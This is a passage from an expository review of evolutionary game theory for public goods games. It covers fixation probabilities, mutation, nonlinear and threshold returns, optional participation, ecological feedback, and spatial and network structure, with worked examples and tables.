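Summing the geometric series gives the fixation probability of a lone cooperator:

(e^(wd) − 1)/(e^(wdZ) − 1).

For a lone defector, d changes sign, and the probability is (1 − e^(−wd))/(1 − e^(−wdZ)).

With Z = 100, N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, d is 0.424. Each time the number of cooperators changes, it falls with a probability of 51.1 percent and rises with a probability of 48.9 percent. This small bias builds up over many steps, so a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about 0.0006, compared with 0.01 without selection. A lone defector takes over with a probability of about 0.042.

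Cooperators are much more likely to take over when they are already common. The probability that X cooperators take over is (e^(wdX) − 1)/(e^(wdZ) − 1), which is 11 percent for 50 cooperators and 65 percent for 90. The replicator equation predicts that cooperators will die out from either starting point. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, found the first closed formula of this kind that holds at any strength of selection. It closely matched the shares of 10,000 runs that ended in cooperation when they simulated a two-person prisoner's dilemma among 20 players.

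The outcome depends strongly on w. At w = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of 0.008, nearly as high as without selection. At w = 1, the probability is about 2 in 10^19, while a lone defector takes over about one time in three. Hauert and McAvoy note that the relevant quantity is w multiplied by the population size, which is why the same players can be strongly affected by chance in a small population but follow the replicator equation closely in a large one. Traulsen and Hauert illustrate this by following populations for four generations, with 20 percent of players starting with a dominant strategy. Among 100 players the possible outcomes quickly spread out, while among 10,000 they stay close together.

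The derivation depends only on the ratio of falls to rises, so the speed of the process makes no difference. The Moran process with exponential fitness has the same ratio as the Fermi rule, e^(wd), and therefore exactly the same fixation probabilities. But if players compare average payoffs and never copy anyone who earns less, a lone cooperator has no chance of taking over when r is below the limit.

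### Rare mutation

In these models, newcomers arise by mutation, a switch to the other strategy that doesn't depend on payoffs, such as a genetic change or a person trying something different. If mutations are rare enough, each newcomer's strategy has either taken over or disappeared before the next mutation, and the population spends nearly all its time in one of the two uniform states. Hauert and McAvoy put the threshold at about 1/Z² mutations per update, because a newcomer's strategy needs about Z² updates to take over when there is no selection. For a population of Z = 100 players, this is one mutation per 10,000 updates, or one per 100 generations.

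At that rate, with the same numbers as before, a population of defectors sees on average about 1,600 cooperating newcomers before one takes over. That takes about 160,000 generations. A population of cooperators falls to the 24th defecting newcomer on average, after about 2,400 generations. The share of time that the population spends in full cooperation is the fixation probability of a cooperator divided by the sum of the two fixation probabilities, which comes to

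1/(1 + e^(wd(Z − 1))),

or about 1.5 percent here.

| r | Defector's lead d | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over | Time in full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.424 | 0.0006 | 0.042 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.232 | 0.0026 | 0.025 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0081 | 0.012 | 40% |
| 6 | −0.152 | 0.019 | 0.0043 | 82% |
| 7 | −0.343 | 0.035 | 0.0012 | 97% |

The switch at r = N, which is abrupt in a very large population, is gradual here, with its midpoint at r = 5.21. At r = 5, where contributing doesn't change a player's own payoff, the population spends only 40 percent of its time in full cooperation.

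Cooperators do better in smaller populations when r is low. With r = 3 and w = 0.1, a population of 20 spends 27 percent of its time in full cooperation. The defector's lead is larger there than among 100 players, but chance more than makes up for it. When the whole population is one group, the defector's lead is c, and the time spent in full cooperation doesn't depend on r. It is 40 percent for five players and about 0.005 percent for 100.

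This changes if mutations are frequent. Hauert and McAvoy found that under weak selection and a mutation rate of 1/Z, the population almost always contains both strategies.

### Recent work on the limit

Researchers have continued to use and extend these results. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, derive the same constant lead and ask what it would take to overcome it. In their model, an outside institution pays every cooperator a reward, which reduces the defector's lead by the same amount. The population spends at least a share q of its time in full cooperation if the reward is at least

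d + ln(q/(1 − q))/(w(Z − 1)).

In the running example, a reward of 0.42 is enough half the time, 0.65 is enough 90 percent of the time, and 0.89 is enough 99 percent of the time. The 0.42 equals the lead itself. Any reward above that protects against chance, and the extra needed shrinks as the population grows.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, generalize the limit to games in which r varies with the number of contributors. When selection is weak and mutation rare, cooperation is more common than defection if r in a group made up entirely of cooperators exceeds N(Z − 1)/(Z − N). The values of r in mixed groups cancel in the sum of payoff differences over every possible number of cooperators in the population. Their simulations of 100 players in groups of five agree with the predicted limit of 5.21 for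 three return functions of different shapes.

### Comparing one's own two options

All the rules above rely on copying. *Introspection dynamics* (Couto and colleagues, 2022) introduced a rule under which players consider only their own options. From time to time, a player compares their current payoff with what the other option would have earned, given what everyone else did, and switches with a probability given by the Fermi function of the difference.

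In the public goods game that difference is the net cost of contributing, c(1 − r/N). Neither the population size nor the behavior of the others enters it, because a player who switches keeps the same groupmates. Leaving mutation aside, a player who revises will therefore cooperate afterwards with probability

1/(1 + e^(wc(1 − r/N))),

whatever that player did before. This is above one half exactly when r exceeds N, so the threshold is back at 5 for groups of five, even in a population of 100. It stays there even if the whole population is one group.

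Takeovers also lose their importance, because a player can start to cooperate without having anyone to copy. With r = 3 and w = 0.1, introspective players cooperate 49 percent of the time in the long run, while imitators in a population of 100 do so 1.5 percent of the time. At w = 1, introspective players cooperate 40 percent of the time and imitators practically never. The bias in a single decision is about the same under both rules, but it accumulates only under imitation, over the 99 steps between one uniform state and the other. When r is below N, introspection makes defection common, but it nearly eliminates cooperation only if players respond strongly to payoffs. At w = 10, cooperation falls to 1.8 percent.

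Foster and colleagues show that if random mutations toward cooperation and defection are equally likely, they pull each player toward cooperating half the time but leave the threshold at N. A mutation bias toward cooperation can override the payoffs. For example, with r = 3, w = 1 and mutation probabilities of 25 percent toward cooperation and 5 percent toward defection, players cooperate 53 percent of the time.

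The rule assumes that players can tell what they would have earned by acting differently. People in an experiment with printed payoffs can do this, but bacteria cannot, and selection among them is more like copying.

Foster and colleagues proved that imitators who share one pool cooperate at most half the time, and this limit held in all 56,000 cases they computed, with two to eight players. Under introspection, players cooperated more than half the time in 90 percent of the cases with r above N. In the other 10 percent, players ignored payoffs and cooperated exactly half the time. Simulations with up to 100 players gave the same pattern.

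They also mixed imitators and introspective players in a population of eight. When r exceeded N, enough introspective players could raise cooperation above one half, and more of them were needed when selection among the imitators was stronger. When r was below N, introspective players lowered cooperation.

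## Returns that are not linear

In the linear game, every contribution adds the same amount to the pool. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, say they know of no such public good outside experiments, where the designers choose the payoffs. When microbes release an enzyme, for example, the benefit usually levels off as the enzyme becomes more concentrated. Archetti and Scheuring think the focus on the linear game has led biologists to believe that cooperation in random groups always needs assortment or repeated play. With nonlinear returns, cooperators and defectors can coexist without assortment or repeated play.

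### Four shapes of return

Returns diminish when each further contribution adds less than the one before. Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019), in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, give the example of prairie dogs. If one alarm call is enough to alert the colony to a predator, a second adds little. With economies of scale, each contribution adds more than the last. The paper's example is microbes that defend themselves jointly against a predator, where two producers may provide more than twice the benefit of one.

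In a threshold game, contributions produce no benefit until enough members contribute, and contributions beyond that number add nothing. According to *Synergy and group size in microbial cooperation* (Cornforth, Sumpter and colleagues, 2015), many invading parasites need a minimum quantity of toxin to overwhelm the immune system. An S-shaped benefit changes more smoothly, accelerating at first and then leveling off. Cornforth and colleagues expect this shape wherever returns increase at all, because no benefit can accelerate forever. Kimmel and colleagues used an S-shaped curve for the benefit of a growth factor that some pancreatic tumor cells release and others use without producing.

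### A multiplication factor that changes evenly

All these shapes fit into the game if the multiplication factor depends on the number of contributors, k. A defector in a group with k cooperators then earns k × r(k) × c/N, and a cooperator earns c less. The within-group gap is still c, but the net cost of contributing changes. If j of the other N − 1 members contribute, a player who joins them gains

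c[(j + 1)r(j + 1) − j × r(j)]/N − c.

The term in square brackets is how much one more contribution adds to the pool, in units of c. In the linear game, this term always equals r.

Hauert and McAvoy studied the simplest alternative, in which the factor runs evenly from r_1 with a single contributor to r_N when everyone contributes:

r(k) = r_1 + (r_N − r_1)(k − 1)/(N − 1).

With this formula, the square bracket becomes r_1 + 2(r_N − r_1)j/(N − 1). The 2 appears because a further contributor both adds a contribution and changes the factor that applies to everyone else's. In random groups the average of j is (N − 1)x, so the difference in average payoffs is

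P_C − P_D = c[(r_1 + 2x(r_N − r_1))/N − 1].

This is a straight line in x, and it crosses zero at

x* = (N − r_1) / (2(r_N − r_1)).

If x* lies between 0 and 1, the outcome depends on whether the line rises or falls. When returns diminish, the line falls. Cooperators then gain ground below x* and lose it above, so the population settles at x*, a mixture of cooperators and defectors. With economies of scale, the line rises, and populations that start below x* end in full defection while those that start above it end in full cooperation.

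Hauert and McAvoy's main example has groups of eight and an average factor of 5. The table gives the consequences for c = 1.

| r_1 | r_N | Gain from contributing if nobody else does | Gain from contributing if everyone else does | Within-group gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.125 | −1.875 | 1 | Stable mixture with 1/16 cooperators |
| 6 | 4 | −0.250 | −0.750 | 1 | Full defection |
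| 5 | 5 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 1 | Full defection |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | −0.438 | −0.188 | 1 | Full defection |
| 3 | 7 | −0.625 | 0.375 | 1 | Full defection below 62.5% cooperators, full cooperation above |

Mild curvature makes no difference to the outcome. With an average of 5, defection takes over whenever r_1 lies between 4 and 8.

In the first row, a lone cooperator contributes one unit and gets 9/8 back, a net gain of 0.125. The seven defectors in its group earn 1.125 each. At x = 1/16, however, cooperators and defectors both earn 0.47 on average across all groups, because about 64 percent of defectors are in groups with no contributor and earn nothing.

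The population would earn most, an average of 2 per player, if half of it cooperated. Full cooperation would earn nothing, because each contribution from the fifth onwards makes the pool smaller. The share of cooperators at the mixture is small because the average factor is kept at 5. With r_1 = 9 and r_N = 8, half the population would cooperate.

The last row is more surprising, since r(k) is below N in every group. Full cooperation is stable there because the eighth contribution raises the pool from 45 to 56 units, and the contributor's share of that increase, 1.375 units, is more than the one unit contributed. Under full cooperation, each player earns 6 units.

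### How far diminishing returns can help

When cooperators are very rare, each is alone in a group of defectors. The payoff difference is then c(r(1)/N − 1) for any return function, so rare cooperators spread in a large population only if r(1) exceeds N. This is the condition of the linear game with r(1) in place of r. Under diminishing returns, a mixture can last only if a lone contributor's share of the return exceeds the contribution c. As Archetti and Scheuring argue, contributors in such a population need no assortment, but the first of them would have gained by contributing anyway.

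Nonlinear returns also help only contributors who receive part of what their own contribution adds. In the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, some cells burst and release a toxin that benefits only the cells that do not. Ackermann and colleagues explained the coexistence of the two types by assortment. Archetti and Scheuring reply that the benefit has diminishing returns, which could maintain the mixture in random groups. However, a cell that bursts receives nothing from its own contribution, so this is an others-only game. In random groups, the defector's lead in such a game is the full cost of contributing, whatever the shape of the returns, so the explanation by assortment looks stronger.

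### Thresholds

Suppose that every member of a group receives a benefit b if at least T members contribute, and nothing otherwise. A player's contribution matters only if exactly T − 1 of the others contribute. Károlyi and Scheuring, in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, accordingly find that the difference in payoffs is the probability of this event multiplied by the benefit, minus the cost:

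P_C − P_D = b × (N − 1)! / ((T − 1)! (N − T)!) × x^(T − 1) × (1 − x)^(N − T) − c.

If one contributor is enough, the game is the volunteer's dilemma. Each player would like someone else to volunteer, but would rather volunteer than go without the benefit. The share of cooperators settles at 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)) from any mixed starting point. With a higher threshold, a lone contributor produces no benefit, so rare cooperators always die out. But if the cost is low enough, cooperators who start above a certain share can persist.

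The next table shows this for groups of five, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4 to each member.

| Contributors needed (T) | Cooperators die out below | Cooperators settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 29% |
| 2 | 8% | 50% |
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 4 | 50% | 92% |
| 5 | 71% | 100% |

At the mixture for T = 3, players earn 2.71 on average, close to the 3 that everyone would earn under full cooperation. Defectors earn no more than cooperators because some of them end up in groups that fall short of the threshold.

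A higher threshold makes cooperation harder to establish but increases the share of cooperators once it is established. The highest cost at which cooperation can persist falls and then rises as the threshold goes from two to four. For T = 3, the cost must be below 37.5 percent of the benefit, because that is the highest possible probability that a player's contribution is decisive. For T = 2 or T = 4, the limit is 42 percent. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, finds more generally that when costs are high enough, low and high thresholds support more cooperation than intermediate ones.

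Cooperation in larger groups requires a lower cost of contributing, because any one player's contribution is less likely to determine whether the group reaches the threshold. In groups of 20 with a threshold of ten contributors, the cost must be below about 18 percent of the benefit.

One objection is that this coexistence is really group selection, because models of it sort the whole population into temporary groups and compare the groups' success. Károlyi and Scheuring answered with a model that does neither. Players collect payoffs from random neighbors, and then two players from different neighborhoods compare their payoffs. This model leads to the same replicator equation, and simulations of 2,000 individuals came very close to the mixtures the equation predicts. As in the linear game, the result depends on comparing players from different neighborhoods.

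Threshold games thus explain how cooperation lasts better than they explain how it begins. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* focuses on them because they are the clearest case in which cooperators "can persist but cannot invade". Something else, such as chance in a small population or assortment among the first cooperators, has to raise the share of cooperators past the dividing point.

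### S-shaped benefits in cells

Archetti and Scheuring connect the linear and threshold games through a family of S-shaped curves. The game is almost linear when the curve is nearly flat at its midpoint, and almost a threshold game when the curve is very steep. The steepness barely affects the stable share of cooperators unless the curve is close to a straight line. They conclude that a threshold game approximates most social dilemmas better than the linear game does.

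Kimmel and colleagues fitted an S-shaped model to an experiment by Archetti and others, who grew mixtures of mouse tumor cells in different amounts of serum. Some of the cells produced the growth factor IGF-II, and others lacked the gene for it. Serum is a nutrient fluid that makes producing the growth factor less worthwhile. At 5 percent serum, the fitted model has a dividing point near 23.5 percent producers and a stable mixture near 78.4 percent. Both disappear at higher serum concentrations. Nobody had measured how many cells share the growth factor, so Kimmel and colleagues tried every neighborhood size from 4 to 40 cells, and their estimates depend on that range. The data fit an S-shaped benefit, but the experiment lasted only four days and did not show a population settling at the predicted mixture.

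Microbes can also vary how much they produce. Cornforth and colleagues modeled populations in which production evolves in small steps between none and a maximum. When the benefit curve is S-shaped, a population that produces very little gains almost nothing from producing slightly more, so production falls back to zero. They call this an "evolutionary trap". With such a curve, production lasts only in groups of intermediate size, because small groups cannot produce enough to reach the steep part of the curve and very large groups divide the benefit among too many members.

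Cells could avoid the trap by quorum sensing, in which they release signaling molecules and judge how crowded they are from the molecules' concentration. In simulations where groups had 5 or 45 members with equal probability, production always disappeared if cells produced at the same rate in both, but it could persist if they evolved to produce only in the larger groups. Cornforth and colleagues also advise testing several starting shares of producers in laboratory experiments, because producers that fail to invade a population of non-producers when rare might still persist when common.

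Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, also let contributions vary in size. In the threshold game, a population that contributes just the threshold amount cannot keep out players who give nothing, but some games with S-shaped returns have a robust state in which players contribute more than half.

### When returns differ between groups

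In another common model, each contribution adds δ times as much as the one before, and r applies to the first. Llabrés and colleagues give the payoff difference in random groups, which in the present notation is

P_C − P_D = c[(r/N)(1 + (δ − 1)x)^(N − 1) − 1].

In a group of five with r = 3, defectors always take over if every contribution adds the same amount (δ = 1). If each contribution adds 20 percent more than the last (δ = 1.2), full cooperation becomes stable, and a population reaches it from any starting share of cooperators above 68 percent.

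*Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models players who do not know in advance whether their group will have increasing or diminishing returns. With groups of five, an r of 3 and a 60 percent chance of increasing returns, the population ends in full defection if each contribution adds 20 percent more or less than the one before. If the difference is 40 percent, the population moves to full cooperation when more than about two thirds of players cooperate at the start.

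Stronger curvature favors cooperation in this model because the value of successive contributions can grow without limit but cannot fall below zero. Increasing returns can therefore outweigh diminishing returns even when fewer than half of the groups have them. Zhu and colleagues also found that full cooperation and a mixture of cooperators and defectors can both be stable, with the population reaching one or the other depending on the starting share of cooperators. This cannot happen in the model when all groups are of one kind.

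Llabrés and colleagues found the same combination when players take part in groups of two sizes, provided that returns increase in groups of one size and diminish in groups of the other. If both sizes have the same kind of return, mixing them only moves the thresholds.

In *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the mix of groups with diminishing and increasing returns change with the players' behaviour. Diminishing returns become more common as cooperators spread, for example because resources run short, and increasing returns become more common as defectors spread. Cooperation can then rise and fall in a lasting cycle, depending on how fast and how sensitively the environment responds.

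### Chance and the one-third rule

In finite populations, selection may be so weak that chance takes a population through every possible mixture of contributors and defectors. If mutation is also rare, the condition that Wang and colleagues proved applies. It depends only on r(N), the multiplication factor when everyone contributes, and it held even in simulations where groups of five had a factor of only 1.1 unless all five contributed.

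A short calculation for a very large population shows why. If every share of cooperators x from 0 to 1 counts equally, a player is equally likely to have any number of cooperators from 0 to N − 1 among the others. Successive contributions add r(1), 2r(2) − r(1), 3r(3) − 2r(2) and so on to the pool, in units of c. These amounts sum to N × r(N) because all the other terms cancel. The average payoff difference is therefore c(r(N)/N − 1), the same as in a linear game with r = r(N).

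In the threshold games with groups of five, a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, r(5) is 4, so defection is more common at every threshold when selection is weak. Hauert and McAvoy found that under strong selection, populations with a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors take an extremely long time to leave it. The condition on r(N) is then a poor guide to how much cooperation to expect.

Under weak selection in a large population with economies of scale, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if x* is below one third. Earlier work had established this one-third rule for two-player games. Hauert and McAvoy extend it to their group game, where the condition becomes 2r_N + r_1 > 3N.

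The one third arises because the fixation probability weights each stage of a takeover in proportion to the number of players who have not yet switched. Early stages therefore count most, and the weighted average share of the newcomer's strategy is one third. Since the payoff difference in this game is linear in x, its weighted average has the same sign as its value at x = 1/3. For other curves, the value at one third is not enough to determine the sign of the average.

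With N = 8 and r_1 = 3, a lone cooperator has a better than neutral chance of taking over only if r_N is above 10.5, although cooperation is more common than defection in the long run once r_N is above 8. If r_N is 7, the dividing point is 62.5 percent cooperators, which is between one third and two thirds, so neither a lone cooperator nor a lone defector has a better than neutral chance. The one-third rule holds only when selection is so weak that its strength multiplied by the population size is still small. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold when population size varies.

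### What the linear game is still good for

The linear game gives correct results for some questions about nonlinear games if r is set to the right value. Setting r = r(1) shows whether rare cooperators can spread in random groups, and setting r = r(N) shows which strategy is more common under weak selection and rare mutation. The linear game also predicts the outcome when returns curve only mildly. It does not reliably show whether cooperators survive once they are common, because that depends on what the last contribution adds, N × r(N) − (N − 1) × r(N − 1), which can exceed N even when r(k) is below N in every group.

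Laboratory experimenters usually make returns linear, so the payoffs match those of the model. The linear game is also useful for studying assortment and other mechanisms that support cooperation, because it rules out the shape of the returns as an explanation. Few returns in nature are linear, so the coexistence of cooperators and defectors there does not by itself show that assortment is at work.

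## Opting out, low population density and fixed neighbours

The basic game assumes that everyone must play, every group has N members, and anyone may meet anyone. Changing any one of these assumptions can keep cooperators in a population when r is well below N, even if each contribution still adds the same amount to the pool.

### Players who may decline

Hauert and colleagues added a third strategy, the loner, who never joins a game and receives a fixed income of σ times the contribution c. From time to time, N random members of a large population receive an offer to play. Loners decline, and the S players who accept share a pool. A player who accepts but finds no partner also receives the loner's income. The value of σ lies between 0 and r − 1, so a loner earns more than a player in a group of defectors and less than one in a group of cooperators.

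In a game with S participants, the net cost of contributing is c(1 − r/S). With r = 3 and c = 1, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.4 in a group of five but raises it by 0.5 in a pair. If a share z of the population are loners, each co-player joins with probability 1 − z, so the number of co-players who join follows a binomial distribution. The next table applies this to N = 5.

| Participants (S) | Net cost of contributing | Probability if z = 0.4 | Probability if z = 0.5 |
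|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no game) | 0 | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | −0.50 | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 35% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 35% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 13% | 6% |
| Average net cost | | 0.06 | −0.04 |

Defectors therefore lead by 0.06 when 40 percent of the population are loners, but cooperators lead by 0.04 when half are. Defectors still earn c more than cooperators in every mixed group, so this is another case of Simpson's paradox. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, sum over all group sizes and find that the defectors' lead is

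P_D − P_C = c[1 + (r − 1)z^(N − 1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z)].

Without loners, defectors' payoff lead over cooperators is c(1 − r/N), as in the basic game. The lead does not depend on the loners' income or on the mix of cooperators and defectors.

Opting out can give cooperators an advantage over defectors only if r is above 2. The smallest possible game has two players, so if r is 2 or less, players never get back more from their own contribution than they put in. If r is above 2, cooperators earn more than defectors once loners are common enough, because most of the remaining games are then between pairs. The 2001 paper proves that the advantage switches from one to the other at exactly one value of z, which is about 0.46 in the example.

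### Cooperators, defectors and loners in turn

Participants do better on average than loners only if enough of them cooperate. If a fraction f cooperate, the average payoff across all participants is (r − 1)fc. With c = 1, this exceeds the loner's income when f is above σ/(r − 1), which is one half for r = 3 and σ = 1.

Suppose that most people are loners and most of the few participants cooperate. Participants earn more than loners, so loners join, and the share of participants who cooperate rises because the groups are small. Once loners fall below 46 percent of the population, the groups are large enough that this share falls. Participation keeps growing until fewer than half of the participants cooperate, and then players start to drop out. When loners are again above 46 percent, the share of participants who cooperate starts to rise and the cycle repeats.

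When r is above 2, every population that starts with all three strategies goes around such a cycle forever under the replicator equation, unless it starts exactly at the balance point. Like a frictionless pendulum, it keeps its starting amplitude. When r is 2 or less, cooperation occurs only in brief bursts, after which the population returns to a state in which nobody plays.

The next table gives the balance point for groups of five with σ = 1.

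| r | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 4 | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 10% |

Raising r brings in more players, but almost all the extra participants are defectors, because a smaller share of participants needs to cooperate for playing to match the loner's income. At the balance point, the proportion of cooperators among participants is exactly σ/(r − 1), whatever the group size, but larger groups reduce participation. In groups of ten with r = 3, loners make up 76 percent of the population at the balance point, and cooperators and defectors 12 percent each. Hauert and colleagues therefore advise raising the loners' income or reducing the group size, rather than raising r, to promote cooperation.

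Over a full cycle, cooperators, defectors and loners all earn σ on average. Under the replicator equation, the loners' share grows at a rate of σ minus the population's average payoff. The share ends the cycle where it began, so its growth rates must cancel out, and the population's average payoff over the cycle must equal σ. The same reasoning applied to the shares of cooperators and defectors shows that each of these strategies also earns σ on average. This is why the title of the 2002 paper refers to the Red Queen, who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. The population is still better off than in the compulsory game, where it would end up earning nothing, but only because of the income available outside the game.

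The closed cycles depend on the replicator equation. When players copy anyone who earns more, simulations with 5,000 players show steady oscillations, even when players sometimes make mistakes or when r, N and σ vary at random. When players switch to the best reply instead, the oscillations die down and the population settles into a stable mixture of the three strategies. In *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025), players compare their latest payoffs only with those of others in the same sample. Since defectors always earn more than the cooperators in their group, cooperators can then recover only by attracting loners.

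### The cycle among students

In *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) tested the cycle with 280 students in 20 groups of 14. In each round, a computer picked six students. Each could take a fixed €1.25 or join the game, and those who joined then decided whether to contribute €1.25 to a pool that the experimenters multiplied by 3.6.

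For the first seven rounds, the students saw invented decisions in which one strategy was the most common. In the eighth round, their own choices followed the predicted order. Most became loners after seeing mainly defectors, cooperators after seeing mainly loners, and defectors after seeing mainly cooperators. Over the next 50 rounds, the most common strategy changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite direction.

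The average shares were close to the model's balance point but did not match it. In the last 15 rounds, about 32 percent of choices were to stay out, compared with a predicted 42 percent. Over the 50 rounds, about 43 percent of those who played contributed, compared with a predicted 38 percent. Cooperators earned €1.32 per round on average and defectors €1.46, both slightly more than the loner's €1.25. The students made a new choice each round, whereas the model's players have fixed strategies, so the experiment supports the order of the cycle better than its exact form.

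### Groups that shrink with the population

Groups can also shrink because there are too few individuals to fill them. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, modeled this by letting payoffs determine birth rates. Individuals live in a habitat with a limited number of places, of which a share z is empty. A group forms from N random places, so it has fewer than N members if any of them are empty. Each individual gives birth at a rate of z(P + b), where P is its average payoff from the game and b is a baseline birth rate. All individuals die at the same rate d.

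Empty places reduce the size of groups just as loners do, so the defectors' lead follows the same formula, with z standing for empty places. When defectors are common, payoffs and birth rates are low and the population thins out. Groups shrink until a player gains by contributing, and cooperators begin to increase relative to defectors. Their contributions raise birth rates and the population grows. As groups get larger, defectors regain their lead.

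This feedback can settle at a point where cooperators and defectors have equal payoffs. The effective group size must then equal r, as Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008) point out in *Ecological public goods games*. With N = 8, r = 4, b = 1 and d = 1.2, the population fills about 48 percent of the places, and about 45 percent of its members cooperate. A population of cooperators alone would fill 70 percent of the places.

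The outcome depends on r and on whether defectors can survive alone, which requires a death rate below the baseline birth rate. The next table gives the regimes for N = 8 and b = 1.

| Death rate d | Range of r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | below 2.08 | Extinction |
| 1.2 | 2.08 to 2.37 | Extinction, in the upper part of the range after growing oscillations |
| 1.2 | 2.37 to 3.52 | Coexistence, after shrinking oscillations |
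| 1.2 | 3.52 to 6.53 | Coexistence, without oscillations |
| 1.2 | above 6.53 | Cooperators only |
| 0.8 | below 2.55 | Defectors only |
| 0.8 | 2.55 to 7.10 | Coexistence |
| 0.8 | above 7.10 | Cooperators only |

Cooperators can eliminate defectors while r is still below 8, because even a population of cooperators leaves some places empty. At r = 6.53 and a death rate of 1.2, about 18 percent of places are empty, which reduces the effective group size to 6.53. At a death rate of 0.8, defectors alone fill only a fifth of the places and the games played have an effective size of 2.55, so the lower limit for cooperators to invade is r = 2.55.

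With a death rate of 1.2, the population can die out at any r if it starts too sparse or with too many defectors. Cooperators also need partners, so with r = 4, a population made up only of cooperators recovers if it fills more than about 1 percent of the places and dies out otherwise. Ecologists call this disadvantage of low density an Allee effect. With a death rate of 0.8, the population always survives.

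Cooperators and defectors can also oscillate forever in this model, but only under narrow conditions. In one case that Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli added in a correction to their paper, lasting oscillations occur at r = 2.76, just below 2.767, where the balance point becomes stable. That example has no baseline births, so the formula can give negative birth rates. Hauert and colleagues found no lasting oscillations in their numerical analysis with a baseline birth rate of b = 1. In his online tutorial *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* (2006), Hauert doubts that the oscillations matter much for biology.

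The tutorial also explains why the feedback needs groups of more than two. A two-player game cannot get any smaller, so r is either always below the group size, and a population that depends on cooperators dies out, or always above it, and defectors disappear.

*Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026) extends the ecological game to networks. It first examines the model without movement between sites, using parameters for which defectors cannot survive alone. Under these conditions, the coexistence point becomes stable at r = 2.99, but populations that start at too low a density or with too many defectors may still die out.

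### Overlapping groups on a lattice

In both of these models, groups form at random. Players with fixed neighbors can instead benefit from cooperators' tendency to cluster. In the usual model, each player hosts a game for itself and its neighbors and joins the games its neighbors host. On a square lattice where each player has eight neighbors, each group has nine members and each player takes part in nine games. A player's payoff therefore also depends on its neighbors' neighbors.

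Suppose that cooperators fill one half of such a lattice and defectors the other, with a straight front between them. A cooperator at the front and the defector directly opposite share six games, in which the defector earns 6c more in total. The cooperator also plays three games with only cooperators, earning (r − 1)c in each, while the defector plays three with only defectors and earns nothing. The cooperator therefore earns more overall if 3(r − 1) > 6, or r > 3. If players copy their most successful neighbor, the front then advances into the defectors' half, as Hauert and colleagues note, even when r is barely more than a third of the group size.

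The threshold depends on how players copy one another and on how many games count toward their payoffs. When players copied more successful neighbors with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, cooperators in groups of nine needed an r of about 3.9 to persist. In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert simulated groups of five in which each player's payoff came from a single game, and found a threshold of 4.53. In *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*, Szolnoki and Chen (2021) give 3.74 when players add up their payoffs from all five games. These two models also differ in how often players copy someone who earns less. In random groups, the threshold would equal the group size, nine or five.

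Loners help cooperators on a lattice too. In Szabó and Hauert's simulations with σ = 1, all three strategies coexisted for r between 2 and 4.60. Defectors invaded areas of cooperators, loners invaded areas of defectors, and cooperators returned to areas of loners, which produced waves that traveled across the lattice. Above 4.60, loners died out, and below 2 only loners survived. However, Hauert and colleagues found that at low r the average payoff on their lattice fell below σ, so the population would have been better off without the game.

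### Which networks favor cooperation

Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, worked out the threshold for any network of neighbors under weak selection. They count selection as favoring cooperation if a single cooperator in a random position has a better than 1/Z chance of taking over the population. The lattice simulations used a different criterion, the survival of cooperators.

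Wang and Su trace strategies backwards in time. Each player's strategy came from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, and so on, so the line of ancestors is a random walk through the network. The sooner the walks of two players meet, the more likely the players are to have the same strategy. Wang and Su calculate the expected meeting times from a set of linear equations and combine them with the payoffs to obtain the critical value of r.

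On a large lattice with groups of nine, the critical value is about 5.79 under the death-birth rule, in which a random player dies and its neighbors compete for the empty place, with fitter neighbors more likely to win.

On a star, where one hub is connected to many leaves that have no other neighbors, the critical value of r is 4. Under the death-birth rule, only the hub can replace a leaf that dies, so payoffs do not matter in that case. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it. Each leaf takes part in two games, one with the hub alone and one with everybody. All leaves get the same return from the big game and the same benefit from the hub's contributions to the small games. A cooperating leaf therefore differs from a defecting one only in contributing 2c and getting back rc/2 from its small game, so it does better if r exceeds 4.

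The star's threshold is lower than the lattice's, but selection on a large star favors cooperation only when contributing already benefits the contributor. A leaf that contributes to both games breaks even at about r = 4, and the hub gains from contributing once r is above about 2. The lower threshold is therefore not evidence that the star overcomes a social dilemma. On the lattice, every group has nine members, so a contributor loses at r = 5.79. Connecting the hubs of many stars lowers the critical value to 4/3 under the death-birth rule, and at that value both hubs and leaves lose by contributing.

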